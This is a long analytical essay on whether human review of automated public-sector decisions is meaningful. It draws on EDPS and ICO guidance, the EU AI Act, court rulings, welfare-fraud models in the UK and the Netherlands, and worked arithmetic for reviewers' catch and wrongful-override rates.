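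The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests evidence an agency could collect. The job description should state that the reviewer may override the system, the override button should be easy to reach, and the agency should record and analyse every override. These records are more persuasive evidence than the job description, since the Polish advisers also had authority on paper. An agency could also show what happened to reviewers after an override, including whether a manager reversed it or asked them to stop overriding.

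Small differences in effort can also weaken a reviewer's authority. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it requires two paragraphs and a supervisor's signature, a busy caseworker has a reason to agree. Asking her to explain a rejection can be justified, because unexplained rejections can hide favouritism. Asking for a short reason whether she accepts or rejects would keep that protection without making agreement easier.

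Authority over a single case is not enough to correct an error that affects thousands. For such errors, the checklist recommends that operators have formal power to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic problem. In 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

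### Competence

The ICO wants reviewers to understand the system, but they also need to understand the decision. Ruth's caseworker has to know both the housing allowance rules and that the software counts income by calendar month, because an expert in only one of these subjects could miss the error.

In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool called EPV-R to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS cites reports that many of them had too little training to interpret its scores or decide how much weight to give them, and that some followed its recommendations uncritically. Their professional experience evidently did not make up for their unfamiliarity with the tool.

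The EDPS recommends training with real examples of the system's failures and clear instructions on how to respond. Reviewers should also know which kind of mistake does more harm in their work. In a benefits office, someone wrongly refused may lose their home, while a wrongful payment costs the agency money that it can sometimes recover.

A training certificate shows only that someone attended a course, and the training can go out of date. If the supplier changes how the software counts income, last year's course may have taught caseworkers to look for the wrong error. This is why the EDPS checklist says agencies should re-examine their oversight procedures at every update. It also suggests periodically testing staff without the system's help, which would show whether they can still reach a decision on their own. An official who can't is likely to struggle to tell when the software is wrong.

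Training has limits, though. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) says that agencies can generally organise meaningful review well for systems that follow explicit rules. Results are harder to explain with machine learning, where a computer works out the link between inputs and outputs. Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper difficulty in a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine. She concluded that the operator could judge only whether the results looked acceptable, and called the monitor's task impossible.

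Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly where the machine is better than the human and the human has no separate evidence. A caseworker cannot recalculate a fraud score built from hundreds of variables, but she can read a payslip, which would be enough in Ruth's case.

### Information

The ICO's wording on information is narrow. The reviewer must consider "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based". Ruth's claim was refused on the basis of her form and her tax records, which both show double pay in May. Read literally, the criterion would allow the caseworker to check those two sources, find that they agree and refuse the claim without looking at the payslips, which show the four-weekly interval.

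In broader draft guidance, the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says reviewers must consider all the data relevant to the decision, which can include facts the algorithm never processed. If they are not free to do so, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one example, an algorithm treats an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud, but a person sees that someone misplaced a comma. In another, an address field is empty because the address is protected. The software may draw the wrong conclusion from the gap, and the reviewer might have to contact the person concerned to learn the reason.

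The draft therefore asks agencies whether reviewers can get information that the algorithm lacks, and whether they can disregard, add to or correct its data. It does not assume that more information is always better, because reviewers may bring their own biases to the extra facts, privacy law limits what they may collect, and people can find further questions burdensome.

*Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) describes the authority's final guidance, published in July 2025, as practical help with questions about people, technology, process and governance. The guidance leaves other parts of the legal test, such as what counts as a decision, to later work.

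To prove that reviewers had the right information, an agency could keep a copy of what the screen displayed and a log of the documents they opened. A log showing that nobody opened the payslips in 300 refusals would be strong evidence of a problem. A log showing that reviewers did open them would prove less, since they could have done so without reading them. Written reasons are stronger evidence if they mention a fact missing from the software's summary, because the reviewer must have found it elsewhere.

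### Working time

None of the ICO's five criteria mentions time. They imply that reviewers need enough of it, because nobody can consider the relevant data in ten seconds, but an agency could work through the list without asking how many files its caseworkers handle in a day.

The EDPS treats time as a separate requirement and says the amount needed depends on the question. An operator can confirm almost at once that a photograph shows a person driving, but deciding whether it shows a traffic offence takes longer. Reviewing Ruth's claim is closer to the second task, and one phone call to her employer could take up the time her caseworker has for several files.

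Performance targets can discourage proper review, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, investigations found that many employees processed them without proper review, partly because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

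The EDPS checklist proposes a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during oversight work. An agency could produce those limits as evidence, together with the targets in its managers' performance reviews. If the two conflict, the targets probably say more about how staff actually work. (How many reviewers an agency needs is a separate calculation.)

### What the AI Act asks of suppliers and agencies

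The EU AI Act divides responsibility for these conditions between the supplier of a high-risk system and the agency that uses it. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its capabilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. The supplier can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the agency to put in place.

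Article 14 also refers to automation bias by name. The system must enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too heavily on its output, particularly when it gives recommendations to human decision-makers. This duty is modest, because overseers who are aware of the bias may still not resist it, and a supplier might try to satisfy the requirement with a warning in the manual. The supplier also has little control over the caseload and management pressure that could make a caseworker defer to the software.

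Article 26 makes the agency responsible for those conditions. The agency must choose suitable people for oversight, give them the necessary support, and follow the supplier's instructions. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which may be too short for a claimant with a slow appeal.

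Article 26 does not mention working time either. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to do the job, but the article also preserves the agency's freedom to organise its own resources, and an agency under financial pressure might rely on that.

The two people who must confirm a biometric match both need competence, training and authority, and they must check the match separately. The EDPS distinguishes between having a second person check the first one's decision and having two people judge independently, without knowing each other's answer. Independent judgement reduces the risk that the first opinion influences the second, and seems closer to what the Act describes.

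EU or national lawmakers can remove the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This may be justified at a busy border or during an urgent search for a suspect. But a false match in these areas can lead to arrest or detention, so the exception may apply where a second opinion would be most valuable.

### How courts have judged review

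In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement in dismissing several drivers was much more than symbolic. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that employees in a specialist risk team had made the decisions and that two of them had to agree. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021. The appeal court's finding entitled the drivers to information about the logic of the automated decisions.

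The ruling concerned a private company, but the same test applies to public bodies under Article 22 of the GDPR. Like the Austrian jobseeker service after SCHUFA, Uber needed evidence of what its staff did, and it lost because it had none that satisfied the court. The 2026 fine is less relevant here because the Dutch authority found that nobody had reviewed those deactivations.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court required less in State v. Loomis (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after police linked him to a car used in a drive-by shooting. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, the tool that predicts future arrests, indicating a high risk of reoffending. He argued that the judge had violated his right to due process by considering the scores, because the company kept secret how it calculated them.

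The court allowed the use of COMPAS, with limits. A judge may not treat the score as the deciding factor in whether to imprison someone or for how long, and has to give independent reasons for the sentence. The report must also carry written warnings. These tell the judge that:

- the company does not disclose how it calculates the scores;
- the scores rely on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual;
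- nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies suggest that it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

A sentencing judge has ample authority and legal training, and can allow more time or order more evidence. But the judge in Loomis lacked information about how the tool weighed its factors, and the warnings do not provide it. A judge can learn from them to be cautious, but not how cautious to be. If a score of 8 out of 10 might be too high for a Black defendant, the judge still doesn't know whether to treat it as a 7 or a 4.

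Loomis's judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted that the score had not determined the result. That may well be right, but a judge cannot easily know how he would have assessed a defendant if he had never seen the number, and an outsider cannot check. The Amsterdam court was more demanding because it wanted evidence of what the reviewers had contributed. (The legal questions differed, so the two rulings do not contradict each other.)

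### Meeting every condition and adding nothing

Suppose Ruth's caseworker has twenty minutes, full authority, recent training and the whole file. The caseworker reads the payslips, sees two paydays in May and concludes, as the software did, that Ruth earned too much. This review meets all five of the ICO's criteria, so the refusal is no longer solely automated, but it is still wrong.

The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when a person is actively involved in a way that improves decisions and is more than a formality. It calls oversight "effective" when it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. Both definitions involve better decisions, but the first focuses on the reviewer's role and the second on the results. Ruth's caseworker did meaningful work in the ICO's sense without being effective in the EDPS's sense. An agency that has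 shown its oversight is meaningful should not claim, on that evidence alone, that it is also effective.

Part of the gap may come from reviewers' aims. Drawing on Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight. Three resemble the ICO's: a means of intervening, access to information and the ability to override. The fourth is "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer wants to reduce the risks to the people affected. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft gives an example of the opposite, in which an insurance intermediary tells both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors not to favour policyholders too often. The assessors could read every file carefully and still help to produce unfair refusals.

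The objection is therefore sound, but the formal conditions still matter because they make useful review possible, even though they don't guarantee it. A reviewer without authority cannot correct an error, and one without the payslips could correct the error in Ruth's case only by luck.

Requiring effective review in each case by law would be difficult. A reviewer who rightly accepts a correct recommendation leaves the outcome unchanged, and that can't make the decision unlawful. We also can't tell whether reviewers catch errors without looking at many decisions, and Ruth needs to know about her own. Courts can more easily examine what the caseworker knew, did and was allowed to do.

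The EDPS checklist suggests that the agency measure how often reviewers detect errors and occasionally plant simulated anomalies in their work. The agency could add fictional claims with Ruth's pay pattern to the ordinary queue. If well-trained caseworkers with enough time refuse most of these claims, giving them more authority will not help. The agency should instead change how the software counts income. This would also fit the checklist's advice not to use a system that often needs human correction until it is fixed.

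## Which cases reach a reviewer

Even a caseworker with enough time, authority and training can correct errors only in the cases she receives, and in large programmes software often selects those cases.

### From a score to a queue

Suppose Ruth's agency receives 10,000 claims in May and has staff to examine 500. A model trained on earlier claims gives each new one a risk score from 0 to 100, and the agency uses the scores to choose which claims to review. If it sets a threshold of 80, Ruth's score of 81 puts her claim in the queue with every other claim that scores 80 or more, whether there are 300 of them or 900. If it sets a quota, staff review the 500 claims with the highest scores, so whether anyone looks at Ruth's claim depends on who else applied that month. The remaining claims go through without review.

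Other systems send a person only the outputs that the software scores as doubtful. Under this rule, Ruth's refusal could go out without a reviewer seeing it, because her form and her tax records agree.

However good the reviewers are, they cannot correct an error in a file that they never open. If the agency retrains the model only on files that staff examined, the model will not improve on those errors either. The purpose of the model matters too, because one trained to find overpayments has no reason to flag a claimant who receives too little. In the UK in 2024–25, mistakes by officials caused £1.2 billion of underpayments and £1.0 billion of overpayments, according to a summary of a parliamentary report by Beyond the Vote (2026). (Total overpayments, which include fraud and claimants' own mistakes, were far larger at £9.5 billion.)

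Technical settings that caseworkers don't see can also change how many cases reach a reviewer. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. She compared eight configurations, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples. All eight agreed with human coders on 68% to 70% of the questions. She then applied the same hypothetical rule to each, sending any output with a score below 0.99 to a reviewer. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the configuration.

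Those shares limit how many disagreements a reviewer could fix. Under the default configuration, the rule flagged 36% of outputs, and 83.6% of the rest matched the human coders. These figures imply that about 126 of the 365 disagreements would never have reached a person. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, about 372 of 378 would have gone unreviewed, so a perfect reviewer could have fixed only about six.

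Yorke did not test reviewers, and a topic label matters much less than a benefit decision. The scores in the reasoning configuration may also come from a point in the text before the final answer, so they may not measure confidence in that answer. But an agency could make the same technical mistake and still truthfully promise that a person checks every output that scores below the threshold.

### The Universal Credit trial

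In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) disclosed that it was testing a machine learning model to help select claims for Targeted Case Reviews. In these reviews, staff ask claimants for documents and check that they are being paid the right amount of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people with low incomes. Stevens explains in *DWP's Targeted Case Review* that the programme builds on earlier checks of 900,000 awards that DWP made under relaxed rules during the pandemic.

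DWP said its staff would always decide the selected cases, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department keeps some of the selection criteria confidential to protect the benefit system, so claimants may not learn why the model picked them.

A few weeks earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. DWP's reply of 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. This is compatible with the trial, since a Targeted Case Review is formally a check on accuracy. But *Targeted Case Reviews* (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, 2023) notes that a claimant's failure to respond is enough to trigger a referral on suspicion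 of fraud. The model can therefore start a process that ends in a fraud investigation without making the referral itself.

Critics object that only 21% of reviews find payment errors. IBTimes UK attributes this figure to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at the University of York, but gives no period or sample for it. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), by academics at the same university, is the first empirical study of the reviews. It is based on interviews with 22 claimants, too few to produce a national rate, so the 21% must come from another source, perhaps official statistics. It is also unclear whether the figure includes underpayments.

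If the 21% figure is right, 79 of every 100 reviews put someone through the process without finding a payment error. Beyond the Vote reports that DWP had completed 1.15 million reviews by early 2026, and at that rate about 900,000 of them would have found no error. The figure presumably describes reviews that DWP selected by its earlier methods, so it isn't evidence that the new model is inaccurate. It could even support the trial, because at 21% staff check almost four correct claims for every error they find, and a model that doubled the rate would reduce this to about 1.4.

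How much that matters depends on how a review affects people whose payments were correct. Tomlinson and colleagues expect some distress even when a review leaves the award unchanged or increases it, because people depend on the money. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026), a claimant describes repeated reviews by a department that knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. We can't tell from her account how common such harm is, but a reviewer doesn't undo it by clearing the claim at the end.

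The harm is greater if payments stop before anyone has checked the case. HMRC, the UK tax authority, stopped child benefit for 23,794 parents in an anti-fraud exercise that used travel records to look for families who had left the country. At least 17,048 of them were entitled to the money, according to Guardian figures in Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń*. One family had missed its flight because a child had an epileptic seizure at check-in. Only about 1,100 parents had turned out not to qualify, and more than 5,500 cases were still open.

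DWP routinely suspended Universal Credit claims that its software flagged. A senior official told MPs that it stopped doing so after feedback from claimants and elected representatives (*Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*).

### What DWP's fairness analyses found

DWP's published fairness figures concern an older model, which scores requests for advances on a first Universal Credit payment. Staff decide the requests it flags, while software approves many of the others. An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. But Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP blacked out parts of the analysis before releasing it, so readers could not tell which age groups fared worse or whether disabled people fared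 better or worse.

DWP published a fuller analysis in July 2025, in *Universal Credit Advances Model*. It compares how often the model referred each group with how often those referrals were correct. A referral counts as correct if staff then refused the advance. A value of 1 means the same likelihood as in the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
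|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 (no significant difference) |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The Administrative Fairness Lab has said that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and non-UK claimants. The 2025 figures support this for older people and non-UK nationals. They suggest the opposite for people who reported an illness, although DWP warns that reported illness is not a proxy for disability in the legal sense.

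Referrals can be equally accurate for two groups and still burden one more than the other. Staff refused roughly the same share of referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals. But the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so they were more than twice as likely to go through a check that ended in approval. By the same calculation, people aged 55 to 65 were at least 2.8 times as likely as the comparison group to go through such a check. These differences would remain even if caseworkers decided every referred request correctly.

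The IMA (2026), a UK watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, examined confidential material and was satisfied that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor. The model may still produce the nationality gap, because other facts about a claim could act as proxies for nationality.

The measure of a correct referral counts every refusal by staff as proof of fraud, so if staff wrongly refused more non-UK nationals, the model would look more accurate for that group. DWP could not test most other groups because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it analysed.

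DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, kept the model running and promised to retrain it. DWP called the human decision the "ultimate safeguard". As sensible precautions, staff do not see the risk rating or learn that a model made the referral, and their work includes a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk.

Using that sample, DWP estimated that the model was 2.9 times as effective as random selection at identifying fraudulent requests. DWP describes the sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". A half-and-half mix could not give a ratio above 2, so DWP presumably sampled both groups at the same rate or weighted the results. The direct savings were small. In a December 2025 letter to MPs, DWP put them at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused.

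### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit. Amnesty International describes the process in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model sent the highest-scoring applications to officials for manual review, but the officials received no explanation of the scores. One of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

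During the investigations that followed, the administration could suspend payments while it demanded documents. If a parent had missed a signature or could not prove they had paid a small contribution to the childcare costs, the administration could reclaim the benefit for the entire year, which left some families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. The administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents, many of them from migrant families, as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Later that year the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data, including in the risk model.

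Officials reviewed the selected applications, so the process included human review in the ordinary sense. But they began with a suspicion they could not examine, and the rules were so strict that a minor mistake was enough to confirm it. They might never have contacted parents who had left out the same signature but had a lower score.

The model does not explain the whole scandal. In the best-known case, officials stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected the childminding agency that all of them used. Officials had chosen that target without the model, and the families were treated much the same as those it flagged. Removing the model would have done little for them unless the administration had also changed its repayment rules and its habit of stopping payments before investigating.

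### Amsterdam's Smart Check

With its Smart Check model, Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system for identifying welfare applications that needed closer investigation, a choice that caseworkers had been making themselves. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun (2025) followed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The city deliberately left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model that let staff see how much each characteristic had contributed to a score.

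In early tests, leaving those fields out was not enough, because the model still wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than other applicants. The team then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted when the model learned. This largely closed the gap in tests.

In 2023 the city piloted the revised model on real applications, and bias appeared in the opposite direction. Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that warranted investigation. Amsterdam abandoned the project that November.

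The bias correction had worked on old cases but failed on new ones, so a city that relied on tests on old cases would have introduced a biased model. Amsterdam and DWP both had people review the cases their models selected, and both found unequal selection. DWP kept using its model while it planned improvements. Amsterdam stopped using its model and went back to selection by caseworkers, which also has a drawback because caseworkers' biases are harder to test and correct.

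### When sorting is itself a decision

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examine what they call *multi-stage profiling*, in which software first sorts people and later steps, often involving a person, depend on the result. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that are solely automated. Binns and Veale argue that the early sorting can itself be such a decision, even if a person acts at the end.

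People in the same system can receive different amounts of human involvement, as did the job candidates whom a tool marked red and green. Early sorting can also limit later choices. An official who awards training places from a shortlist has full authority over the people on it but cannot give a place to anyone the software left out.

It is harder to decide when sorting has a *significant* effect, which Article 22 also requires. The same step may lead to a same-day payment for one claimant and months of investigation for another. If only actual effects count, an agency sorting claims may not yet know whether Article 22 applies. Counting possible effects could extend the article to a great many routine checks.

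The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling, two years later, supports Binns and Veale's view that an early score can be a decision. The ruling does not imply that every selection for a check is a decision. Agencies have always chosen whom to inspect, and a request for one payslip is a small burden. The case for treating selection as a decision is much stronger when it stops a payment, as in the HMRC exercise. A Targeted Case Review falls between these examples, because the money continues at first but a claimant who does not answer can come under suspicion of fraud.

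### Three ways to choose the cases

An agency that reviews only flagged cases makes the best use of a small staff. But if the model flagged 500 of 10,000 claims in May, the agency learns how many of those flags were right and nothing about the other 9,500 claims. The burden of review falls on people whose claims resemble earlier errors or suspected fraud, including honest people in any group the model flags too often.

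The agency could instead automate approvals and have people handle every proposed refusal. Ruth's file would then reach a caseworker however confident the software was, which is this design's main attraction for equity-sensitive decisions. In the advances model, which works roughly like this, most applicants get their money sooner, while those whom the software would refuse wait a median of one extra day, according to DWP's figures. But no reviewer sees wrongful approvals, which can also harm claimants. If the software approves an allowance by mistake, the agency may later ask for a year's rent back. An award that is too low also counts as an approval, so the agency would have to send partial awards to a person too.

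Adding a random sample of the other claims gives the agency evidence about the errors both designs miss. Suppose that 3% of the 9,500 unflagged claims, or 285, contain errors. A random sample of 200 would include about six of them. That is enough to show that some errors never reach the queue, but far too few to show whether they fall mainly on one group, because a group that makes up 5% of claimants would contribute only about ten files. To find out, the agency would have to combine several months of samples or draw more heavily from small groups.

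A random check burdens people who have given no cause for suspicion, though at least they are chosen by chance. The agency can reduce that burden by starting with records it already holds and by continuing to pay people during the check. It should also mix the randomly selected files into the ordinary queue without a label, as DWP does, because a reviewer who knows a file is only there for comparison may read it less carefully.

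## How to measure whether review catches errors

An agency can send the right claims to its caseworkers and still not know whether they catch the software's errors. Green points out that policies rule out rubber-stamping as meaningful oversight but give no standard for judging whether a particular arrangement qualifies. An agency can set its own standard if it measures how often the software is wrong, how often reviewers correct its errors, and how often they replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

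### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that every recommendation is a yes or a no and that reviewers see all of them. Three rates describe what happens:

- *e* is the software's error rate;
- *d* is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct;
- *f* is the wrongful override rate, the share of correct recommendations that reviewers change to wrong ones.

Two kinds of error remain after review. Reviewers miss some of the software's errors, which leaves e(1 − d), and they add errors of their own, which come to (1 − e)f. Together these give:

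**Final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f**

The overrides consist of the errors that reviewers corrected and the correct recommendations that they spoiled:

**Override rate = ed + (1 − e)f**

Without review the error rate would be e, so review helps only if the final rate is lower than that. Writing this as e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f < e and cancelling e on both sides leaves:

**ed > (1 − e)f**

In other words, reviewers have to correct more recommendations than they spoil. (In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. A reviewer who sets an amount of money can replace one wrong figure with another, which should not count as a catch.)

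In this invented example, an agency's software gets 10% of 10,000 claims wrong. The table compares two review teams that both catch 40% of the errors and differ only in how often they replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

| | Team 1 (f = 3%) | Team 2 (f = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors corrected | 400 | 400 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | 270 | 450 |
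| Errors after review | 870 | 1,050 |
| Override rate | 6.7% | 8.5% |

Team 2 overrides the software more often, yet it leaves the agency with more errors than the software would have made alone. A two-point increase in f has a large effect because f applies to 9,000 correct recommendations, while the catch rate applies to only 1,000 wrong ones. With these figures, review stops reducing errors once f reaches about 4.4%.

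More accurate software makes the condition harder to meet. If only 2% of recommendations were wrong, reviewers with the same catch rate would correct 80 errors, so review would reduce total errors only if they wrongly changed fewer than 80 of the 9,800 correct recommendations, or about 0.8%. Review that reduced errors when the agency bought the software could therefore add errors after an update makes the software more accurate, even if the reviewers work as before.

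### What an override rate can prove

Careful and careless reviewers can agree with the software equally often, so a low override rate does not by itself prove rubber-stamping. Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and according to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Suppose, for simplicity, that the advice was a yes or a no and was wrong 5% of the time. Officers who corrected exactly those errors would agree with the software in 95% of cases and leave no errors. If they instead overrode a random 5% of recommendations, they would agree just as often, but the error rate would rise from 5% to 9.5%.

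*Bounds for rating override rates* (2012), a paper on credit ratings, suggests comparing the override rate with the model's expected error rate. If staff override more often than that, they may be making needless changes, or the bank may have overestimated its model's accuracy. If they override less often, they may be overlooking errors, or the model may be better than the bank thought. Even equal rates are weak evidence that reviewers are catching errors. In the invented agency, reviewers who corrected 400 errors and wrongly changed 600 correct recommendations would override 10% of claims, the same as the software's error rate, and would leave 1,200 errors.

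The share of overrides that are right is much more informative. Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, which restates the condition above. Team 1 meets this condition, with 400 of 670 overrides right (60%), and Team 2 does not, with 400 of 850 (47%). An agency can estimate this share by asking experts to re-examine a random sample of overrides, without opening any other files. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists the quality of overrides and evidence that reviewers could change outcomes among the signs that review is substantive.

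That sample shows whether review helps. To estimate the catch rate, the agency also has to re-examine some of the recommendations that reviewers accepted, because these include the errors they missed. Team 1 accepted 9,330 recommendations, of which 600 were wrong, so a random sample of 300 of these would contain about 19 errors.

These calculations count all errors equally. If all 10,000 recommendations are refusals, Team 2 saves 400 people from a wrongful refusal and gives 450 people an allowance they aren't entitled to. An agency could reasonably accept the 50 extra errors, because losing a home is worse than receiving too much money. If a wrongful refusal counts *w* times as much as a wrongful payment, the condition becomes *w* × ed > (1 − e)f, and Team 2 meets it when *w* exceeds 1.125. The agency should choose *w* before it sees the results, or it could pick a weight that makes almost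 any review look successful.

### Results by group and by type of error

If the software is wrong more often for one group, review can make treatment more equal by one measure but not by another. Suppose reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation (f = 0) but catch errors at different rates in two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Software's error rate | 8% | 16% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 30% |
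| Final error rate | 4% | 11.2% |

The gap between the groups' error rates shrinks from 8 percentage points to 7.2, but group B's rate goes from 2 times group A's to 2.8 times. It would therefore be true both for an agency to announce that review had narrowed the gap and for a critic to reply that group B's relative risk of a wrong decision had grown. Equal catch rates would have kept the ratio at 2. Reviewers would have to catch 75% of the errors in group B's claims to bring its error rate down to 4% as well. Publishing the error rates before and after review lets readers calculate both measures, and the most useful number for someone in group B is probably the group's 11.2% error rate after review.

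An average can also hide which errors reviewers catch. If the software makes 500 wrongful approvals and 500 wrongful refusals, reviewers who catch 70% of the wrongful approvals and 10% of the wrongful refusals have an overall catch rate of 40%. But they protect the budget far better than they protect claimants. The ICO's hiring manager, who considered high-scoring candidates and barely looked at low-scoring ones, shows that attention can be this uneven within one job. An agency should therefore calculate d and f separately for approvals and refusals.

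### Working time

Shortening each review from 12 minutes to 3 cuts the time needed for 10,000 reviews from 2,000 hours to 500. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on how the shorter review changes both d and f.

Suppose that Team 1 took 12 minutes per claim to reduce errors to 870. If its members now have 3 minutes, catch only 20% of errors and still spoil 3% of correct recommendations, they leave 1,070 errors. The agency then pays for 500 hours of work that makes its decisions worse than they would be with no review. But hurried reviewers might also leave doubtful recommendations alone. If they spoiled only 1% of correct recommendations, they would leave 890 errors, only 20 more than before, in a quarter of the hours.

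Time logs can't show which of these has happened. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who checked the work of AI agents found errors faster with a new interface and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Logs are more useful for exposing impossibly fast reviews, such as when a reviewer closes a twelve-page file after fifteen seconds.

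### Separating skill from readiness to override

Reviewers may miss errors because they can't recognise them, or because they notice something odd but hesitate to override the recommendation. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to human oversight of unfair as well as inaccurate outputs.

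The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it seems. Wrong recommendations seem more wrong on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the reviewer overrides whenever her impression passes some threshold. Her *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. (It is not the same as the catch rate d.) Her *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold. The usual formulas are:

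**d′ = z(d) − z(f)**

**c = −½ [z(d) + z(f)]**

Here z converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, with 50% at 0 and lower percentages negative. For Team 1, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(3%) is −1.88, which gives a d′ of about 1.63 and a c of 1.07. A positive c means the team is reluctant to override. Team 2 has a d′ of 1.39 and a c of 0.95, so it is worse than Team 1 at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and slightly more willing to override. A reviewer who overrides at random has a d′ of 0, no matter how often they override.

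The table keeps Team 1's sensitivity at 1.63 and changes only its threshold.

| Readiness to override | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Override rate | Errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 30% | 1.6% | 4.4% | about 840 |
| As before | 40% | 3% | 6.7% | 870 |
| Higher | 60% | 8.5% | 13.6% | about 1,160 |

Urging this team to challenge the software more could raise the errors caught from 400 to 600, but also raise the errors left from 870 to about 1,160. No threshold for challenging it would bring the errors left much below 840. To reduce them further, the reviewers need to get better at recognising errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) attributes successful monitoring to the cues available and to people's ability to notice and interpret them, which bad screens, short viewing times and lack of training can impair. For Ruth's caseworker, showing the four-weekly pay interval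 next to the income figure would probably help more than a reminder to be sceptical.

These calculations are approximate because they assume that both kinds of impression follow normal curves with the same spread. They also fail when f is zero, as in the example with groups A and B, because d′ becomes infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds half a case to each count and one case to each total. With few cases, the corrected result depends noticeably on how many files the reviewer saw.

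Experiments suggest that sensitivity can be low. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets from fields such as medical diagnosis and rearrest prediction. When the AI disagreed with people's first judgement, people accepted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.43, which is not directly comparable with the 1.63 above because it covers only cases of initial disagreement.

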